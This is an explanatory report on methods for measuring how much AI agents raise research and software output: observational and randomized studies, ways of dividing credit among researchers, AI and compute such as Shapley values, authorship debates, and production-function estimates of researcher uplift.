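If no single comparison group closely matches the AI users, analysts can combine several. Murphy-Hill and colleagues randomly divided engineers who had never used either agent into ten groups, then combined the groups' merge rates to track those of early adopters over the 15 months before the rollout. They used this combination, known as a synthetic control, to estimate how much the adopters would have merged without agents from January to April 2026. The adopters merged 24 percent more than that estimate, with a margin of error from 14.5 to 33.7 percent.

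As a check, the team repeated the analysis as if the rollout had taken place in October 2025. A large estimate would have shown that the adopters were already pulling ahead, but it was −1 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. This is a good check, but it can't detect something else that changed at the same time as the rollout. For example, if many adopters were working on a product that shipped early in 2026, its launch could explain some of the 24 percent. Another reason for caution is that the team works for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

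### Event studies around first use

An event study lines people up by the week they first used a tool, then follows the difference between adopters and their matches. For a pair whose adopter started *k* weeks ago:

> adopter's output − match's output = the pair's usual difference + βₖ + chance variation

The values of βₖ should be close to zero before adoption, and the later values show the effect week by week. The method assumes that the difference would have stayed at its usual level without the tool. This assumption fails if a researcher starts a new project and tries an agent in the same week, and the earlier data may show no sign of the problem.

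Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, applied this method to more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. People often try new tools when they are about to do a lot of work, so the researchers chose matches who were active on the day the adopter started. They also divided each person's output by that person's earlier average. Half a year after adopting agents that work alongside them, developers were making about 109 percent more commits, not counting those in pull requests created by autonomous agents. The gain was 36 percent for 2022 users of autocomplete, which only suggested code as people typed.

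The first-week gain with agents was much higher, at 259 percent more commits. To find out how much of this was a burst of activity, the team ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Commits jumped 137 percent in the first week with GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and 413 percent with Docker, which packages software to run on different computers. Both jumps shrank quickly. The team found no long-run effect for GitHub Pro and a 23 percent gain for Docker, some of which may be a real benefit. A laboratory that measured only the first weeks after adoption could therefore report a huge effect for almost any tool. Even if Docker's whole 23 percent came from busy periods, an effect of that size would explain only a fifth of the long-run gain with agents.

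The matches came from exactly one year earlier. Many developers now use AI without leaving a public trace, so someone who appears to be a non-user today might be a user, and the real non-users may be unusually inactive. Matching to the past avoids both problems, but the comparison then also captures everything else that changed during the year. If a laboratory doubled its supply of chips in that time, the estimate would mix the effects of agents and extra compute.

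The 109 percent is also an average of individual percentages, which can be much larger than the rise in total output. If one researcher goes from 2 experiments to 4 and another from 40 to 44, the average gain is 55 percent, but together they complete only 14 percent more. Agents raised commits by 217 percent for the least active quarter of the GitHub developers and by 62 percent for the most active quarter. A laboratory interested in its total output should also report the change in that total.

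Mistakes in dating the start of AI use usually make its effect look smaller, because some output produced with AI is counted in the "before" period. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) dates a project's adoption from its first pull request by an agent, and notes that errors in recognising these pull requests would probably weaken its estimates in this way. A laboratory with complete usage logs knows the actual start date.

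The date a company starts using AI is less likely to depend on how busy someone was that week than the date an individual starts. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from an engineering analytics company to compare 718 firms that adopted AI at different times or not at all. Firms need security reviews, legal approval and trials before they buy a tool, and Chen and Stratton argue that the length of this process has little to do with how fast a firm's output is growing. They found that agents increased pull requests by 23 percent. They found no statistically significant rise in completed tasks, and their data ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent. These estimates could still be confounded if, for example, firms buy tools faster when they launch a major project.

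### How large would a hidden confounder have to be?

No laboratory can record everything, but it can calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain its result. For the difference-in-differences estimate:

> bias = effect of the factor on output × (rise in its share among heavy users − rise in its share among light users)

Suppose a user runs 10 more experiments a quarter while in the testing stage of a project. Between the two quarters, the share of heavy users in that stage rose from 20 to 60 percent, and the share of light users rose from 20 to 30 percent. The bias is 10 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 3 experiments, half of the estimated 6. For the testing stage to explain all 6, the share in testing would have had to rise 60 percentage points more among heavy users than among light users.

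The laboratory can compare this requirement with the effects of confounders it has recorded. If changes in seniority and team each explain less than one experiment, a single hidden factor that explains six seems unlikely. But this is a judgment about how large a hidden factor could plausibly be, and it could be wrong. Several modest confounders could also add up to six, because the same people would tend to get extra chips, a new deadline and a better project at once.

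### Controls that remove the effect

An analyst who adjusts for everything in the records to remove confounding can get a badly wrong estimate if AI changed some of those things.

A hypothetical laboratory gives agents to a random half of its researchers and counts adopted changes. The half with agents completes 2,400 experiments and adopts 24 changes, while the other half completes 1,600 and adopts 16. Because the assignment was random, the best estimate is that agents produced 8 more adopted changes. But if an analyst compares only people who ran the same number of experiments, both groups have one adopted change per hundred experiments, and agents seem to have no effect. The agents helped by increasing the number of experiments, so adjusting for that number removes their benefit from the estimate.

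The adjusted figure measures only whether agents made each experiment more likely to succeed, and even that estimate can be biased despite the random assignment. A researcher who completed 25 experiments without agents may be exceptionally able, while one who completed 25 with agents may be average. Comparing the two makes agents look worse than they are.

Adjusting for hours worked raises a similar problem. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill followed 16,223 developers for 43 weeks and compared each developer's weeks with and without GitHub Copilot. According to Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, developers completed about 40 percent more pull requests per hour of active coding time in their weeks of highest use. Measuring output per coding hour helps account for holidays and busy weeks. But if AI writes code while the developer is in a meeting, coding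 hours fall and output per hour rises, even if total output stays the same. If AI encourages people to spend more time coding, the hourly figure misses the additional work.

A safer rule is to adjust for things the laboratory measured before people started using agents, such as earlier output, seniority and project stage at the start of the quarter. The laboratory can report results with and without adjusting for coding hours, as long as it explains that the two results measure different things.

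### What randomized trials have found

Assigning AI at random removes selection, apart from chance differences, because who gets it doesn't depend on ability or workload. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three such trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. A random subset of the 4,867 developers received an AI tool that suggested code as they typed. The tool increased completed tasks by an estimated 26 percent among developers who used it, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 46 percent.

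In METR's better-known 2025 trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Surprisingly, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The trial was small, and it used tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that AI's effect varies between settings as much as the effects measured in medical and economic trials do. On that assumption, repeated trials could find anything from tasks taking 55 percent less time with AI to tasks taking 193 percent more.

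When METR began a second trial in August 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR's February update (2026) covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4 percent less for the new recruits, though both margins of error included no effect.

METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. The trial therefore missed the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9 with AI, plus one that takes 20 by hand and 2 with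 AI. AI cuts the total from 70 hours to 47, or by 33 percent. If the developer holds back the last task, the measured reduction is only 10 percent.

One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR concluded that its estimates were likely a lower bound for these developers. Time was also hard to measure because people worked on something else while they waited for an agent.

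METR listed several other designs. Assigning AI by person rather than by task would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but more of them might refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay might keep more people in the study. METR could also give everyone the same task, as it did in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and were randomly assigned to work with either the model Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

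With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. This design looks very promising for measuring the gain from one model to the next, and recruitment should be much easier because nobody has to work without AI. However, it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a result from one well-defined optimisation task may not apply to research in general.

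### Do the two kinds of evidence agree?

| Study | Design | AI tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Randomized by developer | Autocomplete | 26% more tasks |
| Demirer and colleagues | Event study | Autocomplete | 36% more commits |
| METR, 2025 trial | Randomized by task | Early 2025 | 19% more time per task |
| METR, later trial | Randomized by task | Late 2025 | 4% or 18% less time per task |
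| Demirer and colleagues | Event study | Interactive agents, 2025 | 109% more commits |
| Chen and Stratton | Firms' adoption dates | Agents | 23% more pull requests |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Synthetic control | Agents, early 2026 | 24% more pull requests |

For autocomplete, the event study and the randomized trials roughly agree, which Demirer and colleagues treat as support for their method. This agreement is some support, but the trials' margin of error was so wide that an estimate of 10 or 45 percent would also have agreed. Agreement on autocomplete also can't validate the much larger estimate for agents, because people adopt agents for different reasons.

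The results for agents are easier to compare if time savings are converted into output. A developer who takes 18 percent less time per task can do 22 percent more tasks per hour (1/0.82 = 1.22). That is close to the 23 and 24 percent gains in pull requests, but METR's new recruits gained only 4 percent, and pull requests are not the same as finished tasks. The 109 percent gain is much higher partly because it counts commits, which are smaller units of work. In the same study, all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

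METR's later trial likely underestimates AI's effect because it lost many of the tasks that AI helps with most, while the observational studies likely overestimate it because they probably include some busy periods and unusually able people. The real effect on pull requests may therefore have been close to 25 percent for the agents of 2025 and early 2026. Models have improved greatly since then, so a laboratory shouldn't use that figure for its own staff.

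### When nobody is left to compare with

All these comparisons become harder if one person's AI use affects someone else's output. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. OpenAI reported that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped the sessions to work on other improvements. The team's extra output is a benefit of other people's AI use, but in a comparison of heavy and light users, it would count as the team members' own output, whether or not they used agents.

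In the invented laboratory, light users went from 12 experiments to 14. Perhaps the heavy users' agents fixed a shared tool for launching runs. If that fix explains all of the light users' gain, and agents explain all of the heavy users' gain of 8, then AI caused all 1,000 additional experiments (100 × 8 + 100 × 2). Difference-in-differences would subtract the light users' gain from the heavy users' gain and attribute only 600 to AI (100 × 6).

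AI can also look better than it is when heavy users' work slows down light users. Chen and Stratton found that code reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, and that more of the code needed revision. If light users do much of the reviewing, they have less time for their own experiments, and the gap widens even if heavy users complete no more than before. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) reports that the most active quarter of open-source contributors did less development after Copilot arrived, while the others did more. It attributes the decline to the burden of maintaining AI-assisted code. Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern, because the most active people in one period tend to be less active in the next.

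Chen and Stratton compared whole firms, so their results include the effects that colleagues have on each other. A frontier laboratory can't easily copy this design because it is a single organisation with one main training recipe. It could compare teams, but they share tools and ideas, so some of the benefit of AI would still reach the comparison group.

Near-universal use is a more basic problem. In a laboratory like OpenAI, where even the median researcher uses agents daily, there may be almost no non-users to compare against. The remaining light users probably include managers, people on leave and researchers whose work is poorly suited to agents. An analyst can still compare moderate and heavy users, but this measures the value of additional use, which may be small even if AI as a whole is indispensable. Among the teams in Denisov-Blanch's research, the correlation between token use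 and productivity gains was only about 0.20.

For these reasons, a laboratory has a better chance of measuring the effect of each new model than the effect of AI as a whole. It could give the model to a random half of its teams a few weeks early and compare the two groups' experiments during that time. But the invented laboratory has only 25 teams. If a team's change in output typically varies by 25 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the model, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 points either way. To be confident of the result, the laboratory would need to repeat the trial with several models or find a very large effect.

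## Apportioning credit among researchers, AI tools and compute

People use "credit" to mean who did the work, what would have been lost without each contributor, or who deserves recognition and bears responsibility. These questions can have very different answers, so knowing how much agents added to a laboratory's output doesn't settle how much credit they deserve.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents therefore did nearly all the work, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. Without the agents, the project might have ended 74 percentage points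 lower, though the researchers could have got further with more time. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so there would have been no project without them, and Anthropic would have been accountable for any errors in the result.

Anthropic attributes more than 80 percent of its merged code to Claude, and METR judged that AI caused about 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration. The two figures are similar but largely unrelated, because Claude could write nearly all the code and cause almost none of the acceleration if people would otherwise have written the same code just as fast.

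### Shares of lines, hours and dollars

The simplest way to divide credit is to count hours, but there is no good reason to treat an hour of a person's time as equal to an hour of a chip's. Suppose the near-duplicate filter took 4 hours of the researcher's time, 20 agent-hours and 500 chip-hours of experiments. The researcher put in 17 percent of the hours if you leave out chip-hours, and less than 1 percent if you include them.

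Converting everything to dollars gives a common unit. At $150 an hour for the researcher, $3 for an agent and $2.50 for a chip, the costs are $600, $60 and $1,250, so AI's share is 3 percent. If the price of the model halves, AI's share falls to under 2 percent, although the agents did the same work. Costs are useful for budgeting, but they don't measure how much each input contributed.

### Statements of who did what

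Many scientific journals ask authors to describe their contributions using CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a standard list of roles such as developing the idea, writing software and checking results. A laboratory could attach a similar statement to each adopted change:

| Role | Near-duplicate filter |
|---|---|
| Proposed the idea | Researcher |
| Wrote the code | Agent, with one correction by the researcher |
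| Designed the test | Researcher and agent |
| Ran the experiments | Agent |
| Judged the evidence sufficient | Researcher's team |
| Answers for the change | Researcher |

Mathematicians are starting to disclose how they use AI. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, recommends disclosing AI use by function, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. The paper opens with its own, which says that a model helped find examples, search for legal precedents, recall words and prepare the bibliography, and that a human did all the writing. According to Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, when 6 percent of preprints credited AI with a substantial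 research contribution. Some of the rise could come from greater willingness to admit AI use.

You can't add up roles to get percentages of credit, but recognition doesn't have to total 100 percent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* has three equal main contributors, and Chan and colleagues say in a footnote that each of the three may put their own name first on their CV.

### Removing one contributor at a time

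To find out what would have been lost, imagine the project without each contributor in turn. Suppose an improved filter cuts the compute needed for a training run by 10 percent, and call this a value of 10. "Compute" here means the chips for experiments, and "AI" includes the chips that the agents themselves run on. With fewer contributors, the laboratory would have found a worse filter or none:

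| Contributors | Value |
|---|---:|
| Researcher, AI and compute | 10 |
| Researcher and compute | 6 |
| Researcher and AI | 3 |
| AI and compute | 1 |
| Researcher alone | 2 |
| AI alone | 0 |
| Compute alone | 0 |

Removing the researcher reduces the filter's value from 10 to 1, a loss of 9. The loss is 4 when AI is removed and 7 when compute is removed. These losses add up to 20, twice the filter's value, because much of that value depends on more than one contributor and is counted once for each contributor it depends on.

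Contributors who can replace each other have the opposite problem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of certain calculations, hours apart. If you remove either company, the other has still proved the conjecture, so each company's contribution counts as zero.

When judging a paper as human work, Guo would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit for indispensable contributions such as choosing the problem. This would stop people from claiming much credit for routine work. But a researcher's credit would shrink whenever a better model came out, even though the research hadn't changed. The rule is also one-sided, since it doesn't reduce AI's credit for work that a competent researcher could have done in an afternoon.

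Removal is still the right way to estimate a research speedup. In this example, that means comparing 10 with 6. The losses from removing researchers or compute would overlap with the loss from removing AI, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

### The Shapley value

If the shares must add up to the total, the standard solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each contributor's share is the value it adds when it joins the project, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could join one at a time.

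| Order of arrival | Researcher | AI | Compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researcher, AI, compute | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Researcher, compute, AI | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| AI, researcher, compute | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| AI, compute, researcher | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Compute, researcher, AI | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Compute, AI, researcher | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.2** | **1.7** | **3.2** |

In the top row, the researcher arrives first and adds 2, AI raises the value from 2 to 3, and compute raises it from 3 to 10. The averages sum to 10, apart from rounding. In general, if *v*(*S*) is the value that a group *S* would produce and there are *n* contributors, contributor *i* receives:

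> φᵢ = sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of members in the group, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those members arrive before *i*. For AI, the sum is 1/3 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (3 − 2) + 1/6 × (1 − 0) + 1/3 × (10 − 6), or about 1.7.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

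- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of the whole result.
- **Symmetry:** two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** a contributor's share of two results combined is the sum of their shares of each.

The rule handles the two proofs of the same conjecture sensibly, giving each company half the credit. But it is a method for dividing credit fairly, and people can easily mistake its result for an estimate of AI's effect. Without AI, the laboratory would have achieved 6, not the 8.3 left after subtracting AI's 1.7 from 10.

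The shares also depend on how you list the contributors. If a researcher, AI and compute are all indispensable to a result worth 12, each gets 4. If you split compute into two budgets, one for training models and one for testing them, and both are indispensable, each of the four contributors gets 3. Compute's total share rises from 4 to 6 because it is now listed as two contributors.

### Why the logs can't supply the values

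The usage log and the research records can show how the laboratory developed a filter worth 10. They don't contain the other six values in the example, because those values are for projects that never took place. Ten contributors could form 1,023 groups, and the laboratory would have observed only one of them.

The lab could ask the researcher to guess what they and the compute would have achieved without AI. If the plausible range is 4 to 8, instead of exactly 6, the loss from removing AI is between 2 and 6, and AI's Shapley value is between 1.0 and 2.3. The guess also depends on how much time you allow. With two more months, the researcher might have reached 10 without AI, in which case AI's contribution was to save two months.

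A randomized trial could estimate the average value without AI for some kinds of work. A frontier laboratory is very unlikely to operate for a quarter without researchers, or without chips, to measure the corresponding values.

Sometimes credit can't be divided by evidence alone, even if we know the value of what every combination of contributors would produce. Suppose a researcher and an agent produce a result worth 10 together and nothing apart. If we measure credit by how much value would be lost without each contributor, each gets 10. The Shapley value gives each 5, but only because its symmetry axiom requires equal shares here. A split of 8 and 2 would also add up to 10, and no experiment could show that it was wrong.

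### How well AI chooses experiments

In the example, AI and compute without the researcher are worth only 1. This value may be out of date if models can now choose good experiments themselves.

The most direct evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested models and 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. Each participant had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip, and only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent did the programming for everyone, so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt.

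Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, and the difference is mostly due to salaries. Dividing credit in proportion to cost would therefore give Opus 5.5 much less credit than the experts, even though it used compute more efficiently.

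This is impressive, but it doesn't show that researchers are unnecessary, because people chose the problems and, in most runs, supplied a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The strongest experts were also better at judging whether a small gain was real. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, while the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

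None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. But the experts' submissions didn't either, so this is a weak argument for giving people more credit.

*TasteVal* also shows why it is hard to separate AI's contribution from that of compute. Jaffe and Sherburn define skill at choosing experiments as a multiplier on compute, so doubling the skill has the same effect as running the same hardware for twice as long. A laboratory that doubles both has four times as much effective compute. Whichever doubling you count first adds an amount equal to the original compute, and the other adds twice that amount, so the credit each receives depends on the order of counting.

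Anthropic tested models' judgment on 129 moments in real work, from January to March 2026, when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem with Claude had taken a detour. It showed the models only the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

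Claude's 64 percent win rate comes from moments that Anthropic deliberately chose because the researcher could have done better, so it is not the rate at which Claude beats researchers in general. In a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time, which makes it less likely that the judge simply preferred AI suggestions. If all research moments resembled one set or the other, Claude would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if the researcher could have done better in over two-thirds of them. Nobody followed the models' suggestions to see where they led.

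Models have done worse at choosing between whole projects. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The model Fable 5 agreed with their preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. The preferred proposals may not have led to better research, though, and *TasteVal* has the advantage of scoring actual results.

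If models improved until AI and compute could produce a filter worth 7 without the researcher, the researcher's Shapley value would fall from 5.2 to 3.2 and AI's would rise from 1.7 to 2.7. Removing AI would still reduce the filter's value by 4, from 10 to 6. A laboratory that published only Shapley values could therefore report a growing contribution from AI in a year when AI made no more difference to its results than the year before.

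### Selected ideas, shared tools and failed attempts

Suppose a model proposes twenty data filters, one of which is good, and a researcher has a 40 percent chance of picking it. If a good filter is worth 10, the expected value is 4. It would be 0.5 if the filter were picked from the list at random, and 1 if the researcher had only their own ideas. Removing the researcher therefore lowers the expected value by 3.5 and removing the model lowers it by 3, so both the selection and the list deserve credit. The laboratory can make this kind of estimate only if it keeps the nineteen rejected filters. If it keeps only the chosen one, the model will appear to have proposed a single, very good filter.

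An agent that builds shared infrastructure, such as the data loader for all 4,000 experiments, deserves some credit, but not credit for every experiment. A better estimate of its contribution is how long the laboratory would have waited for a replacement. If an engineer could have written an equally good loader in two weeks, the agent saved the laboratory up to two weeks in total.

A model is shared infrastructure that depends on other people's work. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of compute to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked whether their private material in Codex could have played a role. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026),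 OpenAI said that it had not accessed their data during the project and that the approaches appeared to differ. But it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. To measure any such contribution by removal, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the data.

Failed attempts are easy to leave out when assigning credit. Suppose a team tries fifty filters at $200 each, and only the last one works. The linked record for that filter shows a cost of $200, but finding it cost $10,000. Removing any one failure would have changed little, but without any of the 49 the team might not have known where to look. It makes more sense to treat the line of work as one project and count everything that went into it.

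OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding its ten results at roughly $2,000. The blogger Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. If it had tried 100 problems at a similar cost each, the ten results would have cost about $20,000, including the failed attempts.

### Ranges, small changes and groups of results

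There is often no single correct way to divide credit, so a laboratory can publish the range of values that each contributor adds, depending on the order in which the contributors are added. In the example, the researcher adds between 2 and 9, AI between 0 and 4, and compute between 0 and 7. These ranges are wide, but they do show that AI's contribution depends heavily on which other contributors are already present. Uncertainty about the missing values would widen the ranges further.

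Managers rarely need to divide up the whole result anyway. They usually want to know whether to buy more chips or give researchers a larger budget for agents, which depends on the effect of a little more of each. Suppose that near the laboratory's current mix of inputs:

> progress = constant × researchers^0.5 × AI^0.2 × compute^0.3

Suppose a laboratory models progress as proportional to researcher effort to the power 0.5, multiplied by AI use to the power 0.2 and compute to the power 0.3. Ten percent more compute then raises progress by 2.9 percent, and ten percent more AI use raises it by 1.9 percent. The laboratory could estimate these effects by giving randomly chosen teams slightly larger compute or AI budgets. Because the exponents add up to 1, it could also assign 50 percent of the credit to researchers, 20 percent to AI tools and 30 percent to compute. But the formula implies that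 there would be no progress without AI, which is plainly false, so it is useful only for small changes.

Credit is easier to apportion for a group of results than for a single one. If the laboratory adopted 40 changes last year, and trials suggest it would have adopted 30 without agents, then agents account for 10, and nobody has to decide which 10. Random errors in guesses about individual changes also tend to cancel out in a large group, though errors that everyone makes in the same direction do not.

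### Who signs the paper

Mathematicians have been arguing about credit and responsibility more openly than research teams at AI laboratories have. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) holds that both belong to humans, not automated systems. It also asks mathematicians to disclose their tools and try to find the earlier work behind an AI-assisted result. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

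OpenAI takes a different view. In May 2026, when its model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, the company listed only "OpenAI" as the author. In *Ten advances*, it argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about, but it accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a co-author of the declaration calling it "extremely political" for OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and no credit.

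Anthropic listed Claude as an author of its disproof of the Erdős conjecture, as a reader of Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) pointed out. On an earlier paper, four physicists instead added OpenAI's Kevin Weil as a co-author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?*.

Many publishers wouldn't accept these arrangements. Most follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI authors because software can't take responsibility for a paper. The Association for Computing Machinery requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the contents. It doesn't allow collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name individual authors to publish in the association's journals.

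In the same Computational Complexity post, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow accepts OpenAI's company-wide credit for the Erdős result, comparing it to the paper on the Higgs boson by nearly three thousand physicists. But he thinks OpenAI should list everyone who worked on the model. Once the company releases the model, outsiders who use it to solve another problem would only need to disclose its role. This rule doesn't assign credit according to who did the work, since the model might do identical work in both cases.

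Responsibility can stay with people even when AI makes a measurable difference. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) describes a trial in which an AI second opinion raised the diagnostic accuracy of 70 clinicians from 75 to 82 percent, while the clinicians remained responsible for the diagnoses. Bjerre defines an author as the person who can answer for the work. A laboratory could apply the same standard to its training recipe by requiring a named person to understand and approve each change, however much of it an agent wrote.

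Hiring and promotion are a separate matter. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose basing these decisions more on talks, discussion, mentoring and collaborative work, and less on a list of papers. That approach would also suit an AI laboratory, especially one that has promised to keep linked records out of appraisals.

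## From more output to faster progress

Managers and outside evaluators usually care more about how much AI speeds up the whole laboratory than about who deserves credit for a filter. They can estimate the speedup in two ways. One is to take a measured rise in output, such as merged code, and calculate how much it should speed up research. The other is to measure how fast the models are improving and work backward to AI's contribution. METR and its staff have tried both for Anthropic, and the two estimates agree less than they appear to.

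### The eightfold rise in code

Anthropic gives more than one baseline for its figure. It first says that engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025, but later compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. It also reports that output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 through 2024, so using 2024 alone or all four years as the baseline should give about the same result.

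Including 2025 raises the baseline, because output had started to climb by then. If 2025 averaged 1.6 times the earlier level, the simple five-year average would be 1.12 times that level, and eight times the average would be about nine times the 2024 level. This discrepancy is small compared with the ones that follow, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain.

Anthropic writes of the "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure of eight is total code divided by the number of contributors, so the median contributor's output may have grown by more or less than that.

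### From code to researcher uplift

If researchers produce eight times as much code, how much more research do they get done? To answer this, Kwa uses a production function, a formula that economists use to turn quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The simplest common one is called Cobb-Douglas:

> research value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the answers people gave when asked. "Other work" includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with it at all, so it stays constant, and only the code term changes:

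> researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.8

Hiring 2.8 times as many people would help less than an uplift of 2.8, since they would have to coordinate.

The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa admits is very uncertain. If coding took 30 percent of researchers' time before AI, the uplift is 1.9, and if it took 70 percent, the uplift is 4.3. The uplift is 2 if coding took one third of their time, so Kwa's main claim, that coding agents alone have more than doubled what researchers can do, holds only if coding took more than that.

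If coding fills half the week and becomes eight times as fast, adding up the time the same tasks would take gives an uplift of only 1.8, and no coding speed could raise it above 2. This calculation keeps the mix of tasks fixed, while in Kwa's model extra code has some value even if nothing else increases. For example, a researcher who can set up an experiment in ten minutes may run it instead of spending an afternoon arguing about whether it would work.

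### Why substitution hardly changes the answer

How far code can replace other work is an open question, so Kwa also tries a more general formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, can vary. The higher σ is, the more easily one input can replace the other. When σ is low, the two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

> research value = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

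If AI makes an hour of coding *g* times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then:

> researcher uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. Outsiders know neither *g* nor σ. But they do know that code output rose eightfold, and that gives a second equation:

> rise in code output = g × (share of time spent coding now ÷ share before AI)

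Kwa solves the two equations together for different values of σ:

| σ | Speed of coding per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

In the row for σ = 2, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers increase the share of their time spent coding from 50 to 83 percent. Each hour then needs to produce only 4.8 times as much code to reach eight times the total. In the row for σ = 0.5, researchers soon have more code than they can use and move to other work. Because they spend so little time coding, it must be 23 times as fast to reach the same total. The uplift is nearly the same in both rows because the smaller speedup applies to much more of the week.

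This is a good reason to measure how much code people produce as well as how fast they code. If a laboratory knew only that coding was eight times as fast per hour, the uplift could be anything from 2.2 (σ = 0.5) to 4.5 (σ = 2). Output is more informative because it reflects where researchers chose to spend the time they saved.

The stability is partly luck, though. For values of σ near 1, the percentage change in uplift for each unit of σ is roughly

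> β × (1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

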